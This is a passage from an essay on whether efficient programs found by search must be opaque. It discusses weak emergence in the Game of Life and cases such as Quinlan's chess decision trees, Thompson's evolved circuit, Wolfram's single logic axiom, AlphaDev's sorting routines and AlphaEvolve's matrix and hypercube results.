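People can also prove how particular patterns behave. A glider is a group of five live cells that returns to the same shape after four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. Checking those four steps proves that a glider in empty space will travel forever.

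In Conway's Game of Life, a glider is a small pattern that moves across the grid. Some larger patterns produce gliders at regular intervals, and others destroy any glider that hits them. Conway proved that the game is universal by combining such patterns into logic gates and the gates into a computer. People can explain why the resulting pattern computes, even though nobody can predict the results of all the programs it might run.

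### When correctness depends on how the process turns out

The fourth premise is most plausible when the property people care about is the outcome of an irreducible process. Merge sort gets closer to an ordered list with every comparison, so an invariant can describe its progress, but other processes may never get visibly closer to their result.

Bedau's main example is whether the R pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, grows for ever. After 100 steps, it has produced five stable blocks, one oscillating pattern, a glider and some unstable clusters. By step 150, it has only three blocks but two gliders, and nothing suggests that the growth will stop, let alone when. It continues irregularly until step 1,103, when it settles into debris that fits a region of 51 by 109 cells, apart from the gliders that have flown off.

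A search for a five-cell pattern that settles after exactly 1,103 steps might return the R pentomino. Anyone could verify the result by running the pattern, but there may be no better explanation of why it takes 1,103 steps than the run itself. Wolfram similarly searched for a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps.

Every program has some invariant, because "this is one of the states that the program reaches" is true at every step. But that invariant is useless as an explanation if we can only learn what those states are by running the program. An irreducible process may therefore have no useful invariant, but it could still have one, and nobody has shown that the R pentomino lacks a useful one.

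Even here, simulation alone isn't enough. Running the pattern to step 1,103 shows only that it hasn't grown without limit so far. To conclude that it never will, someone has to recognise that the remaining pieces are stable, oscillating or moving away, and that they won't meet. The arguments for this are short, like those for a single glider.

### Bedau's weak emergence

Bedau uses the R pentomino to illustrate what he calls weak emergence. In a system made of small parts that change according to a rule, a fact about the whole system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the outside conditions, including the starting state, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step. Bedau intends this as a claim about which derivations exist, not about human ability. A being that could calculate far faster than any person would still have to run the simulation.

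Another of Bedau's examples is whether a pattern produces a glider within 100 steps. Some cases are easy, such as an empty grid, which never will. For most patterns, there seems to be no way to tell except by watching. One random pattern that Bedau ran had a glider emerging by step 26, and another had none after 115 steps. Yet someone who runs many random patterns can measure how often gliders appear and state the result as a simple statistical law.

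The idea of weak emergence comes close to the fourth premise. Bedau says that a derivation by simulation can be too detailed and unstructured for anyone to understand how it works. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, he describes a weakly emergent system as one whose global behaviour "has no simple explanation". His *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008) bases the idea on "explanatory incompressibility".

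But his definition applies to individual facts, and a program can have some facts that are weakly emergent and others that aren't. Merge sort's invariant implies that its output is in order, but discovering exactly which list it outputs for a given input takes nearly the full number of comparisons. Weak emergence makes a program opaque only if the emergent fact is that the program gives the right output, since that is the fact that needs explaining.

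### Replies to Bedau

Bedau admits he knows of no proof that simulation is the only way to answer his questions about the R pentomino and gliders, but he argues that such claims can still have strong empirical support. That support is mostly the fact that people have found no shortcut, which is also the main evidence that Rule 30 is irreducible. This evidence can't rule out a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

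*Setting the Demons Loose* argues that irreducibility rules out prediction only if the prediction must cover all cases, reach indefinitely far ahead or be perfectly precise. It objects that no real science meets these standards, so every natural phenomenon would count as emergent by that test.

The paper supports this with a result by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who grouped neighbouring cells of an automaton into blocks and described each block by a single value. This can turn Rule 110 into a much simpler rule, such as Rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0. Rule 0 is easy to predict, but all we learn about Rule 110 from it is that blocks with the value 1 never appear after the start, which is not a very informative invariant.

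The objection is weaker for programs than for nature. A weather forecast can be slightly wrong and still be useful, but a list with two items out of order isn't sorted. It is stronger for programs that can score well despite some errors, as neural networks usually can.

Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that Bedau's definition is too broad. A grid of cells with no pattern may also be derivable only by simulation, but it contains nothing that needs explaining. She therefore also requires the state of the whole to be compressible, meaning that it has a description shorter than a cell-by-cell list. Her version makes explicit that a state can be easy to describe even when deriving it takes a long simulation.

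Berenstain also defends weak emergence against the philosopher Jessica Wilson's objection that Bedau's definition describes only the limits of our knowledge. *Determinism, predictability and open-ended evolution* (2012), by the philosopher Philippe Huneman, likewise argues that the unpredictability is objective. This dispute matters less for opacity, which is relative to what people know anyway. It matters more whether a derivation without simulation exists, because people might find it if it does.

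Bedau's definition of weak emergence settles part of that question for programs that accept infinitely many inputs. In its standard form, the definition requires a fact to be derivable by a finite simulation. No finite simulation can show that such a program is correct on every input, so its correctness can't be weakly emergent in this sense. It can be derived only by an argument that covers all the inputs together, perhaps leaving a limited number of cases to run, and if there is no such argument, it can't be derived at all.

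## Found programs and designs that resisted explanation

Wolfram found Turing machine 600720 while studying computation for its own sake. Searches with more practical aims have also produced results that baffled the people who ran them, including a chess program, an electronic circuit, radio chips and an axiom for logic. Each result is efficient in its use of some resource, but it is evidence that efficiency makes programs opaque only if that efficiency caused the bafflement. Most of these results could be baffling for at least one other reason.

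### Quinlan's chess trees

In 1978 the AI researcher Donald Michie set an exercise for a course he taught at Stanford University, about the chess endgame of king and rook against king and knight. The program had to recognise positions in which the side with the knight is to move and is already lost, because its opponent can answer any move by capturing the knight or giving checkmate. Ross Quinlan, a visiting professor from Sydney, solved the exercise and went on to a harder version, in which the side with the rook moves first. Michie describes the results in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985).

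Quinlan used an algorithm called ID3, which learns a decision tree from examples. A decision tree is a series of questions about a position, where each answer determines either the next question or the verdict. ID3 takes a small set of positions with known verdicts, builds a tree that gets them all right, and looks for exceptions among the other positions. It then adds exceptions to the set and builds a new tree from scratch. It repeats this until it has checked enough new positions without finding an exception.

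For the harder version, Quinlan chose 49 attributes of a position for the tree to test. From 715 examples, ID3 took 34 seconds to build a tree with 177 nodes, which Michie counts as 84 tests. (If every test had two outcomes, 177 nodes would mean 88 tests, so either some had more or one of the figures is slightly off.) The tree was as accurate as a search program Quinlan had spent months writing for the same task, and it ran five times as fast.

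A chess master who looked at the tree could not understand it. Michie stresses that it was "just a total blackout", without even a few glimmers of sense. His group in Edinburgh repeatedly saw the same thing with other chess material, as did industrial partners working on process control and on finding faults in circuit boards.

The tree is faster because a search program has to try out moves and replies, while a well-balanced tree with about ninety possible endings can reach a verdict in six or seven questions. The tree's advantage also grew with difficulty. Michie (1982) put the hand-written search at about 30% less efficient than the tree on one problem and about 400% less efficient on a harder one.

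It is less clear that the speed caused the opacity. ID3 picks whatever question best separates the examples it has, and the order of questions need not match any order in which a player would think. One chess idea may be scattered over several branches and mixed with others. A player's version would probably include some questions that the tree can skip, so part of the opacity may well come from saving time. But ID3 had no measure of readability, as the second premise of Wolfram's argument would lead us to expect, so it did not deliberately trade readability for speed.

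Another of Michie's examples shows that the same general approach can produce rules that experts like. Researchers at the University of Illinois gave a learning program 307 cases of diseased soybean plants, each with 35 measurements and a confirmed diagnosis. They also interviewed a plant pathologist, Barry Jacobsen, and wrote down his rules. On 376 new cases, Jacobsen's rules were right 83% of the time, and 93% after he worked hard to improve them. The learned rules got one case wrong. Jacobsen adopted the learned rules as his reference in place of his own.

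So machine-made rules can beat an expert's and still make sense to the expert. Michie's group also had some success with chess by having people divide the problem into parts first, a remedy called structured induction. The endgame therefore didn't require a tree as opaque as Quinlan's. Comparing the tree with Quinlan's search program doesn't show how much slower a readable version would have been, because the search program worked in a completely different way.

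### The human window

Michie's worry about opaque programs began with a different endgame, king and queen against king and rook. Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories had computed the best move for each of about four million positions by working backwards from the end of the game. Michie (1985), in *Human Window on the World*, recalls how Thompson presented the look-up table at a conference in Toronto in 1977. Two International Masters played the queen's side, which should nearly always win, but repeatedly failed to beat the table's defence.

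They then wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence, and neither the table nor Thompson could supply any. Michie said the program lacked a "conceptual interface".

Thompson built the table backwards from the end of the game, so each entry follows from entries nearer the end, and a short argument shows that every move in it is best. That explains the program by one standard, but it doesn't teach anyone how to play. The masters wanted a strategy they could remember and use at the board.

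Michie's idea of a *human window* combines two requirements. Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, set them out using four kinds of program for this endgame:

| Program | Memory | Processing | Can a person follow the reasons? | Can a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of all moves and replies | least | most | yes | no |
| Rules that pick a subgoal, then a short search | little | moderate | yes | yes |
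| Rules that match types of position to moves | more | little | yes | yes |
| Table of every position | most | least | no | yes |

The human window is the middle of the range, where a person can both understand a program and carry it out. At one end, anyone could use a printed table, like a telephone directory, without knowing why its entries are what they are. At the other, a full search requires knowing only the rules of chess, but nobody can hold enough moves in their head to carry it out.

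Van Emden and Vellino therefore conclude, contrary to the first premise, that if memory and processing both cost money, the cheapest program will usually lie between the two extremes. Slightly more memory saves the search program a lot of time, and slightly more processing saves the table a lot of memory. Programs in the middle use ideas such as "drive the king to the edge of the board", which is why van Emden and Vellino say that introducing concepts that matter to people "saves dollars".

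Quinlan's tree is a counterexample to the hopeful half of that argument. It also lies in the middle, using far less memory than a table of positions and far less processing than a search, but the chess master couldn't follow it. Programs in the middle can work with or without human concepts, and minimising memory and processing can produce either kind.

Michie wanted programs to be understandable because people sometimes have to supervise them. Van Emden and Vellino retell one of his examples, from the Dutch steel company Hoogovens in the 1970s. The company automated a rolling mill and kept its operators on to override the computer if something went wrong. The operators couldn't understand what the mill was doing under computer control, so they intervened when it was running well. After they learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they needed to. Engineers wrote the control program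 from mathematical models they presumably understood, rather than finding it by search, and it was opaque only to the operators.

### A circuit that tells two tones apart

The best-known case is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in 1996. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small cells that a computer can rewire by loading new settings. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

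Thompson explains in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* why many people thought this impossible. He allowed the circuit only 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells, with no clock and no outside components. A cell reacts in less than 5 billionths of a second, while one tone repeats every thousandth of a second and the other every ten-thousandth. The circuit therefore had to measure intervals tens of thousands of times longer than the delay of any cell.

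The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each a complete setting for the 100 cells. A computer loaded each candidate onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones in random order, and scored the difference between its average output voltages for the two frequencies. In an earlier attempt, Thompson had scored only whether the voltage was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, and the search had failed. Rewarding small improvements allowed the search to succeed, much as in Silva's example of the hidden number.

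The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts regardless of the input. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no visible mistakes. The whole run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held the outputs of as many as possible constant without changing the circuit's behaviour. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding one of them constant badly impaired the circuit's behaviour. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

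The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly within 5 °C of 31.2 °C, the range the chip had stayed in during evolution. When Thompson heated it to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, its output for one of the tones became unsteady. When he moved the design to a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

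### What the 1999 analysis explained

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell then put considerable effort into analysing the circuit, and published their findings in 1999. They treated each cell as an ordinary logic gate, drew the resulting diagram and divided it into three parts, A, B and C.

When the input goes high, all the loops in parts A and B stop within 20 nanoseconds and stay still. Part C is a loop that holds the output steady. The input stays high for 500 microseconds in the slower tone and 50 microseconds in the faster one, and for almost all of that time nothing in the circuit seems to change. But within 200 nanoseconds after the input falls, the output correctly indicates the length of the pulse that just ended.

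They could explain the last stage. When the input falls, A starts to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on how long the pulse lasted, and B and C turn that difference into a steady output. A simulation reproduced this and also accounted for the unconnected cells. These cells lie on or next to the paths that carry signals from A to B and C, where the exact delay is crucial. Changing the delays in the simulation had similar effects to interfering with the cells.

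The researchers could not explain how a pulse affects A's later oscillation when A is inactive during the pulse. They monitored signals from every loop, measured power consumption, and built a small detector on the chip for very brief signals, but found no activity. A simulation of the whole circuit failed to do the task, and so did a copy built from separate chips. After ruling out several alternatives, including heating of the chip, their best guess was that some unintended store of electric charge slowly fills or empties during the pulse.

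Because of those failures, Thompson's circuit provides little evidence about whether an efficient *program* has to be opaque, and none about computational irreducibility. Everything about machine 600720 follows from its table of rules, so anyone can run an exact copy, whereas the rules of Thompson's circuit, read as logic, don't perform its task. The unexplained part was a fact about a particular piece of silicon, so the gap was in physics or measurement.

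Efficiency is also a doubtful cause of the circuit's opacity because the score didn't include size. The search was limited to 100 cells, but a circuit earned no reward for using 32 of them rather than 60. Thompson suggests that the number is small because circuits in searches like his tend to become less vulnerable to mutation, and having fewer cells that matter is one way to achieve this. He does claim that the circuit uses much less silicon than a human designer would need, but admits that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers".

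Thompson also gives the reason that seems most convincing. Engineers break a design into parts and restrict how the parts can affect one another, because otherwise they couldn't work out what it will do. A clock, for example, ensures that each gate has settled before anything reads its output. Thompson deliberately removed these restrictions so that evolution could use anything the silicon did. Removing them let the circuit use fewer components and also made it hard to explain. This supports a version of the first premise, although Thompson had removed the readable structure before the search began.

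### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Machine-designed radio chips are the most recent practical case. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University designs radio-frequency circuits, which send and receive signals in phones and radar. Engineers usually start from a familiar arrangement of metal shapes and adjust it. According to Princeton University (2025), the group instead starts from the required performance and works backwards to a design that is often counterintuitive.

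Calculating how a metal layout responds to radio waves takes a long time, so the group trained a neural network to estimate the response quickly. This makes it practical for a search to score a huge number of layouts. For a structure 0.3 millimetres square, the group reported a design time of about six minutes, compared with 21 days by conventional means.

Sengupta wrote in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that one amplifier's layout looked more like "an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code" than the usual symmetrical structures, according to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*. The prototypes reportedly beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and energy efficiency. AInauten News' *AI Is Designing Radio Chips That Humans Couldn’t Even Imagine*, a summary of the same article, dates one such amplifier to 2023 and gives its range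 as 30 to 100 GHz. These are the designers' own claims, reported second-hand, though the group's work won the top award at a leading microwave conference in 2022.

Unlike Thompson's circuit, these chips use physics that engineers can model. A radio wave at 100 GHz is 3 millimetres long in open space and shorter inside a chip, so even a tiny structure can cover a noticeable fraction of a wavelength. Each piece of metal therefore affects the fields around the others, and no piece has a separate function. Designers can use the standard equations to predict what the whole layout will do, but the equations don't provide a short explanation of why this pattern works and a slightly different one doesn't.

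The chips' good performance may not depend on their strange appearance. Suppose a layout is a 16 × 16 grid in which each square is either metal or bare. There are 2²⁵⁶ such layouts, and only 2¹²⁸ of them have left-right symmetry. A search that doesn't require symmetry would be very unlikely to return a symmetrical layout unless symmetry improved the score or the search was biased towards it. The chips could therefore look like QR codes simply because irregular layouts far outnumber symmetrical ones.

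Separating the two causes would require repeating the search with only regular layouts allowed and measuring how much performance was lost. Comparing against human templates isn't a fair substitute, since nobody chose them by searching all the regular layouts. According to an abstract for a talk at the 2026 International Microwave Symposium, there is no reason to believe that the conventional approach, with its standard templates and slow adjustments, is optimal in any sense.

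### The shortest axiom for logic

Wolfram's shortest single axiom for logic avoids the problems of hardware, because there is nothing physical about it. The axiom uses one operation, NAND, written here as a dot, so *a*·*b* is 0 only when *a* and *b* are both 1. Everything in ordinary true-or-false logic can be written with NAND alone. In 1913 the logician Henry Sheffer gave three axioms from which all the laws of NAND follow. Wolfram enumerated possible axioms by length and found a single one that does the same job:

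```
Sheffer, 17 operations
    (a·a)·(a·a) = a
    a·(b·(b·b)) = a·a
    (a·(b·c))·(a·(b·c)) = ((b·b)·a)·((c·c)·a)

Wolfram, 6 operations
    ((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c
```

Sheffer's axioms are readable with a little practice. Since *a*·*a* is "not *a*", the first axiom means that "not not *a*" is *a*. In the second, *b*·(*b*·*b*) is always 1, so the axiom means that *a*·1 is "not *a*". The third is the rule for multiplying out brackets in logic.

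Wolfram's axiom doesn't correspond to any familiar law, but it is easy to check. If *c* is 0, the first half, (*a*·*b*)·*c*, is 1. In the second half, *a*·*c* is 1, so (*a*·*c*)·*a* is "not *a*". Since *a* and "not *a*" are never both 1, the second half is also 1, and the left side is 1·1, which is 0. If *c* is 1, the first half is 1 only when *a* and *b* are both 1, and the second half is "not *a*". The two halves can't both be 1, so the result is 1.

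The hard part is showing that every true equation about NAND follows from the axiom. Many true equations are too weak for this. Sheffer's first axiom, for instance, would also hold if *a*·*b* meant *a*, so it can't define NAND by itself. To show that Wolfram's axiom is enough, one has to derive Sheffer's three axioms from it using only substitution. An automated theorem prover found a derivation, which is very long. Each step is easy to check, but most of the intermediate results look as arbitrary as the axiom. In essays from 2018 and 2025, Wolfram returned to the question of whether anyone can understand the proof.

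Of the practical and theoretical cases, this one fits the first premise best, because the search minimised exactly the resource in question, the number of operations in the axiom. Sheffer's version uses 11 more operations, but it states three separate laws, each with a recognisable role. Combining them into one axiom made it shorter, but the reader now has to prove those laws before doing anything else.

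Even so, the case involves two searches, and the second, by a theorem prover, didn't select for the kind of brevity that helps people. A theorem prover keeps whatever intermediate results lead to the goal, so its proof may be longer and more tangled than necessary. One long proof doesn't establish that every proof is long, so the case can't show that the opacity is unavoidable.

A program can also be hard to understand just because it is long, whether or not it is efficient. Nobody can keep thousands of unrelated steps in mind, however simple each one is, or the four million entries in the chess table. Quinlan's tree is better evidence that efficiency can make a program opaque, because its 84 tests fit on a couple of pages.

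### Code that does nothing

Genetic programming, the usual name for evolving programs, produces opacity unrelated to efficiency. Unless the programmer limits their size, the evolved programs tend to grow much faster than their scores improve. Researchers call this growth *bloat*, and much of it is code that has no effect on the result.

Useless code can spread because it protects the rest. Suppose that a program has *a* instructions that matter and *u* that don't, and that a mutation changes one instruction at random. The chance that it hits a useless one is

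*u* / (*a* + *u*).

If a program consists of 20 useful instructions, every mutation changes a useful instruction, and most such changes do harm. Adding 180 useless instructions means that nine in ten mutations have no effect. The padded program's offspring are much more likely to keep working, so padding becomes common even though it doesn't improve the score. There are also far more long programs than short ones with any given behaviour, so a search that moves among equally good programs tends to drift towards long ones.

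The same pressure would have had the opposite effect on Thompson's chip. His designs had a fixed length of 1,800 bits, so the only way to reduce the share of harmful mutations was to rely on fewer cells.

Bloated programs can be very hard to read. Suppose a program has 300 lines that run only if *x*² is less than 0, and otherwise returns *x* + 1. A reader who knows that squares of real numbers are never negative can skip all 300 lines. Evolved conditions are seldom that easy to rule out, and no general method can determine whether a program will ever reach a given line.

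Penalising length in genetic programming makes the resulting programs smaller and usually clearer. Cutting a program from 200 instructions to 20 removes clutter, but cutting it further can remove steps that a reader would have recognised, as when Massalin's superoptimiser reduced the sign function from eight instructions to four. Opaque programs found by genetic programming may be inefficient, so their efficiency needs to be checked before they are used as evidence that efficient programs are opaque.

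### Which cases people hear about

All these cases are famous at least partly because they are baffling, so they are a poor guide to how often searches produce opaque results. For example, if one found program in ten is opaque, but people are 20 times as likely to write about an opaque program as a clear one, 69% of the published cases will be opaque.

Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) quotes Jon Bird and Layzell on the difficulty of working out how their evolved electronic oscillators functioned, even those that worked within the rules of the experiment. The same article mentions that a number of evolutionary algorithms have produced designs that other inventors had patented. Few people retell those results, but they are at least as informative, since a patent has to describe how an invention works.

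Reports also tend to describe a case as it stood when it was least understood. A press article by Clive Davidson, now online at swisswuff.ch as *Creatures from primordial silicone*, described Thompson's circuit as a machine that nobody understands. That was fair when he wrote it, but two years later Thompson and Layzell could explain everything except how the circuit registers the length of a pulse. People have also since explained some busy beaver machines that once seemed just as impossible to understand.

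There is also a bias in the other direction. An engineer who can't justify a design may discard it without telling anyone, especially where a failure would be dangerous, and people who use found code in large programs may never examine it closely enough to notice that they don't understand it. Nobody knows which bias is larger. To estimate how common opacity is, someone would have to choose the tasks in advance, run the same search on all of them and try to explain every result.

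## Found programs that people later explained

AlphaDev's search built sorting routines one instruction at a time, and they were published with an explanation. Mathematicians ran another search that produced a program for finding large structures among permutations, and the program baffled them for only a few days. Strassen's method for multiplying matrices took much longer to explain.

### One instruction fewer

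Software libraries sort long lists by breaking them into pieces and passing the smallest pieces to very short routines. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi et al., 2023) describes how DeepMind trained a system, AlphaDev, to write such routines. AlphaDev adds one processor instruction at a time. Its score depends on whether the program sorts the test inputs correctly and on either the program's length or its measured running time.

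| Routine sorts | Instructions, AlphaDev | Instructions, best human version |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 3 numbers | 17 | 18 |
| exactly 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
| exactly 5 numbers | 42 | 46 |
| up to 3 numbers | 21 | 33 |
| up to 4 numbers | 37 | 66 |
| up to 5 numbers | 63 | 115 |

The human versions are sorting networks. Each comparator takes four instructions: a copy, a comparison and two conditional moves. Three comparators, plus three instructions to load the numbers and three to store them, make 18.

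AlphaDev saved the eighteenth with what Mankowitz and colleagues call the swap move. Call the numbers A, B and C. The first comparator puts B and C in order, and the other two then have to put the smallest of the three in first place. An ordinary network computes min(A, B, C) for this. But B is already no larger than C, so

min(A, B, C) = min(A, B),

and one copy becomes unnecessary. The largest number is max(A, C). The middle one is max(min(A, C), B), which is just A, unless A lies outside the range from B to C, in which case it is the nearer end of that range.

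On a personal web page dated five days after the paper, Justine (2023) printed the old routine with the redundant copy marked and described the whole task as three compare-and-swap operations. A second trick, the copy move, works in a network for eight numbers because earlier comparisons guarantee that D is at least min(A, C), so min(A, C, D) equals min(A, C). The routine for up to four numbers is also easy to describe. It sorts the first three, then inserts the fourth if there is one.

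These explanations cover the departures from a standard network, but not why a five-number routine can save four instructions and a four-number routine none. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, settled the four-number case by exhaustive search. With AlphaDev's kinds of instruction, sorting four numbers takes at least 28 instructions, including eight that load and store the numbers. Their search ran on an ordinary notebook computer and was about a hundred times as fast as AlphaDev. For three numbers, it listed every shortest routine, and they timed them all to find the fastest.

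Mankowitz and colleagues also claimed to have proved, by searching about 10³² programs, that no routine for sorting three numbers has fewer than 17 instructions. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives two shorter routines. One has 14 instructions and contains a loop. It puts the first two numbers in order, and if the third is smaller than the second, it swaps the second and third and repeats. The other has 15 instructions and no loop. It uses the results of three comparisons to choose a row in a table that lists where each number belongs. The table takes up another 24 bytes, which the instruction count doesn't include. AlphaDev worked with a limited set of instructions, and the claimed minimum can only hold within such a limit.

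Neri's 14-instruction program is both shorter and easier to read than AlphaDev's, because its loop saves space and shows that a step repeats. This goes against the first premise, that efficiency removes readable structure, at least when efficiency is measured by program size.

In the C++ library that adopted AlphaDev's routines, sorting five numbers became up to 70% faster, but sorting more than 250,000 became only about 1.7% faster. Part of the gain came from avoiding jumps, which a plain sorting network also does. For five numbers, the library uses a 43-instruction version instead of the 42-instruction one because the longer version translated into more efficient C++. Neri then wrote a three-number sort in C++ as three plain compare-and-swaps, without AlphaDev's swap move. In his benchmarks, AlphaDev's routine took between 1.06 and 1.29 times as long as his, which recent compilers turn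 into 18 instructions. The more readable version was therefore also the faster one, although these are one critic's timings on a few machines.

### Strassen's seven products

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough:

```
m1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)        c11 = m1 + m4 - m5 + m7
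m2 = (a21 + a22) b11               c12 = m3 + m5
m3 = a11 (b12 - b22)               c21 = m2 + m4
m4 = a22 (b21 - b11)               c22 = m1 - m2 + m3 + m6
m5 = (a11 + a12) b22
m6 = (a21 - a11)(b11 + b12)
m7 = (a12 - a22)(b21 + b22)
```

Strassen didn't use a computer search, but his list of seven products looks as if it came from one. Anyone can multiply out the brackets and confirm that the method works. For example, m3 + m5 is a11·b12 + a12·b22, which is the top-right entry of the product. But this check doesn't explain why seven products are enough, rather than eight.

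Several people have since derived the list from simpler ideas. In *Designing Strassen's algorithm* (2017), Joshua Grochow and Cristopher Moore start from three vectors of length 1 in the plane, *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, which are 120 degrees apart. The vectors add up to zero. For any 2 × 2 matrix *M*, the three numbers *wᵢ* · *Mwᵢ* add up to 3/2 times the trace of *M*, which is the sum of its diagonal entries.

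The goal of the derivation is a formula for the trace of *ABC*, where *C* is an extra matrix. This trace is the sum of the entries of *AB*, each multiplied by a different entry of *C*. A formula with seven terms, each a product of one factor from *A*, one from *B* and one from *C*, therefore gives a way to compute *AB* with seven multiplications. In each term, the factor from *C* determines which entries of *AB* the product of the other two contributes to.

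Now consider the product

[*wᵢ* · *A*(*wⱼ* − *wᵢ*)] × [*wⱼ* · *B*(*wₖ* − *wⱼ*)] × [*wₖ* · *C*(*wᵢ* − *wₖ*)]

and add it up over all 27 choices of *i*, *j* and *k*. If two of the indices are equal, one of the differences is zero and the product disappears. That leaves the six choices in which all three indices differ.

Multiplying out the differences splits the same total into eight sums. One is 27/8 times the trace of *ABC*. Another is −27/8 times the product of the three separate traces. In each of the other six, one index appears only once, and adding up over that index gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃, which is zero. Therefore

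tr(*ABC*) = tr(*A*) tr(*B*) tr(*C*) + 8/27 × (the six remaining products).

The first term takes one product and the rest takes six, for a total of seven. The first term is Strassen's m1, the trace of *A* times the trace of *B*. His other six products look different from the six here only because he used different coordinates. Hans de Groote proved in 1978 that every seven-product method is Strassen's after a change of coordinates.

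This explanation came 48 years after the method, and showing why six products are too few still takes a separate proof. The explanation also works less well for larger matrices. The same argument with *n* + 1 vectors in *n* dimensions gives *n*³ − *n* + 1 products, which is 61 for 4 × 4 matrices. Treating each matrix as four 2 × 2 blocks and using Strassen's method twice takes only 7 × 7 = 49.

### From 49 products to 48

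DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a reinforcement learning system, got below 49 in 2022. It multiplied 4 × 4 matrices with 47 products, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The same month, *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z₂⁵ˣ⁵* (2022) gave a 47-product scheme for the same arithmetic. (The letters in its title are the initials of AlphaTensor's thirteen authors.)

For ordinary numbers, the record stayed at 49 multiplications until 2025, when AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs with the help of language models, found a scheme with 48. The saving carries over to larger matrices because these schemes never assume that *xy* equals *yx*, so the entries can themselves be matrices. When the scheme is applied repeatedly to blocks within blocks, the number of multiplications needed for *n* × *n* matrices grows as about *n*^2.792, compared with *n*^2.807 for Strassen's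 method.

Checking such a scheme is routine. Each of the 16 entries of *A*, paired with each of the 16 entries of *B*, must contribute the right amount to each of the 16 entries of the result, which makes 4,096 equations. Solving these equations is hard, and it is possible to find a solution without learning why it works.

AlphaEvolve's scheme used complex numbers, which include the square root of −1, but they do not explain why it worked. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) presented a version without them.

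The same paper does this for another of AlphaEvolve's schemes, which multiplies a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix using 63 products instead of the usual 84. Any scheme remains valid, with the same number of products, if we change the coordinates of the input matrices and undo the change in the result. The paper finds a suitable change using four symmetries of the scheme and an algebraic search. The change multiplies some of the coordinates by the square root of −1. Every number in the scheme then becomes an ordinary fraction, so AlphaEvolve had evidently found a simpler scheme written in awkward coordinates.

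*A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a numerically more accurate scheme that still uses 48 products. This case is only partly explained. A change of coordinates makes a scheme tidier, but it doesn't explain why 48 products are enough in the way that the three vectors explain why seven are.

### A cube hidden among shuffles

AlphaEvolve also produced a program that mathematicians later explained fully or almost fully. The work began with a network that has a point for each of the *n*! possible orders of *n* numbered cards, and a line between any two orders that differ by one swap. The question was how large a hypercube this network contains.

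A hypercube of dimension *d* has 2^*d* corners, one for each string of *d* binary digits, and an edge joins two corners if their strings differ in one digit. In *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of orders that could serve as opposite corners of a hypercube. They scored each pair by its "d-invariant", a number from algebra that is quick to calculate and that they suspected was related to large hypercubes.

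They could reach 2*n* − 4 by hand for even *n*. They first tried FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that also evolves programs with a language model, and it roughly matched their construction for about $10. AlphaEvolve did no better than 2*n* in the first few hours. When they let it run overnight, it returned a program whose score grew faster than any fixed multiple of *n*.

Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, recalls that he and his colleagues had a program that performed well, but they didn't know why. It took them several days to "decompile" it into something with human meaning. Most of the code turned out to be irrelevant. The program included an optimisation routine that they believe almost never ran, and a search through many recursive constructions that always chose the same one.

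They also noticed that doubling the number of cards from *n* to 2*n* doubled the score and added *n*. A single card scores 0, so this pattern gives 1, 4, 12 and 32 for 2, 4, 8 and 16 cards, and *m* × 2^(*m*−1) for 2^*m* cards.

| Cards | Score, construction by hand | Score, AlphaEvolve's construction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 28 | 32 |
| 32 | 60 | 80 |
| 1,024 | 2,044 | 5,120 |

When *n* is a power of two, the part of the program that mattered followed a simple rule. The card in each position is the position's number with its binary digits reversed. With eight cards, position 1 is 001, which reverses to 100, so it gets card 4. The full order is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7. The opposite corner of the hypercube is the same list backwards. Ellenberg and colleagues had already found this pair for eight cards but hadn't noticed the rule.

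To see why it gives a hypercube, we can draw each order of the cards on a square board with 2^*m* rows and columns, where a mark shows which card is in which position. We can divide the board into equal rectangles with 2^*m* squares each, such as 2 × 8, 4 × 4 or 8 × 2 on a 16 × 16 board. The corners of the hypercube are exactly the orders that have one mark in every rectangle, for every choice of shape.

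A rectangle twice that size then contains two marks, and either the left or the right one is higher, which is one binary choice. The larger rectangles come in *m* shapes, with 2^(*m*−1) rectangles of each shape, so there are *m* × 2^(*m*−1) choices. Ellenberg and colleagues proved that every combination of choices gives exactly one order. With four cards, for example, there are four choices, so 16 of the 24 possible orders are corners.

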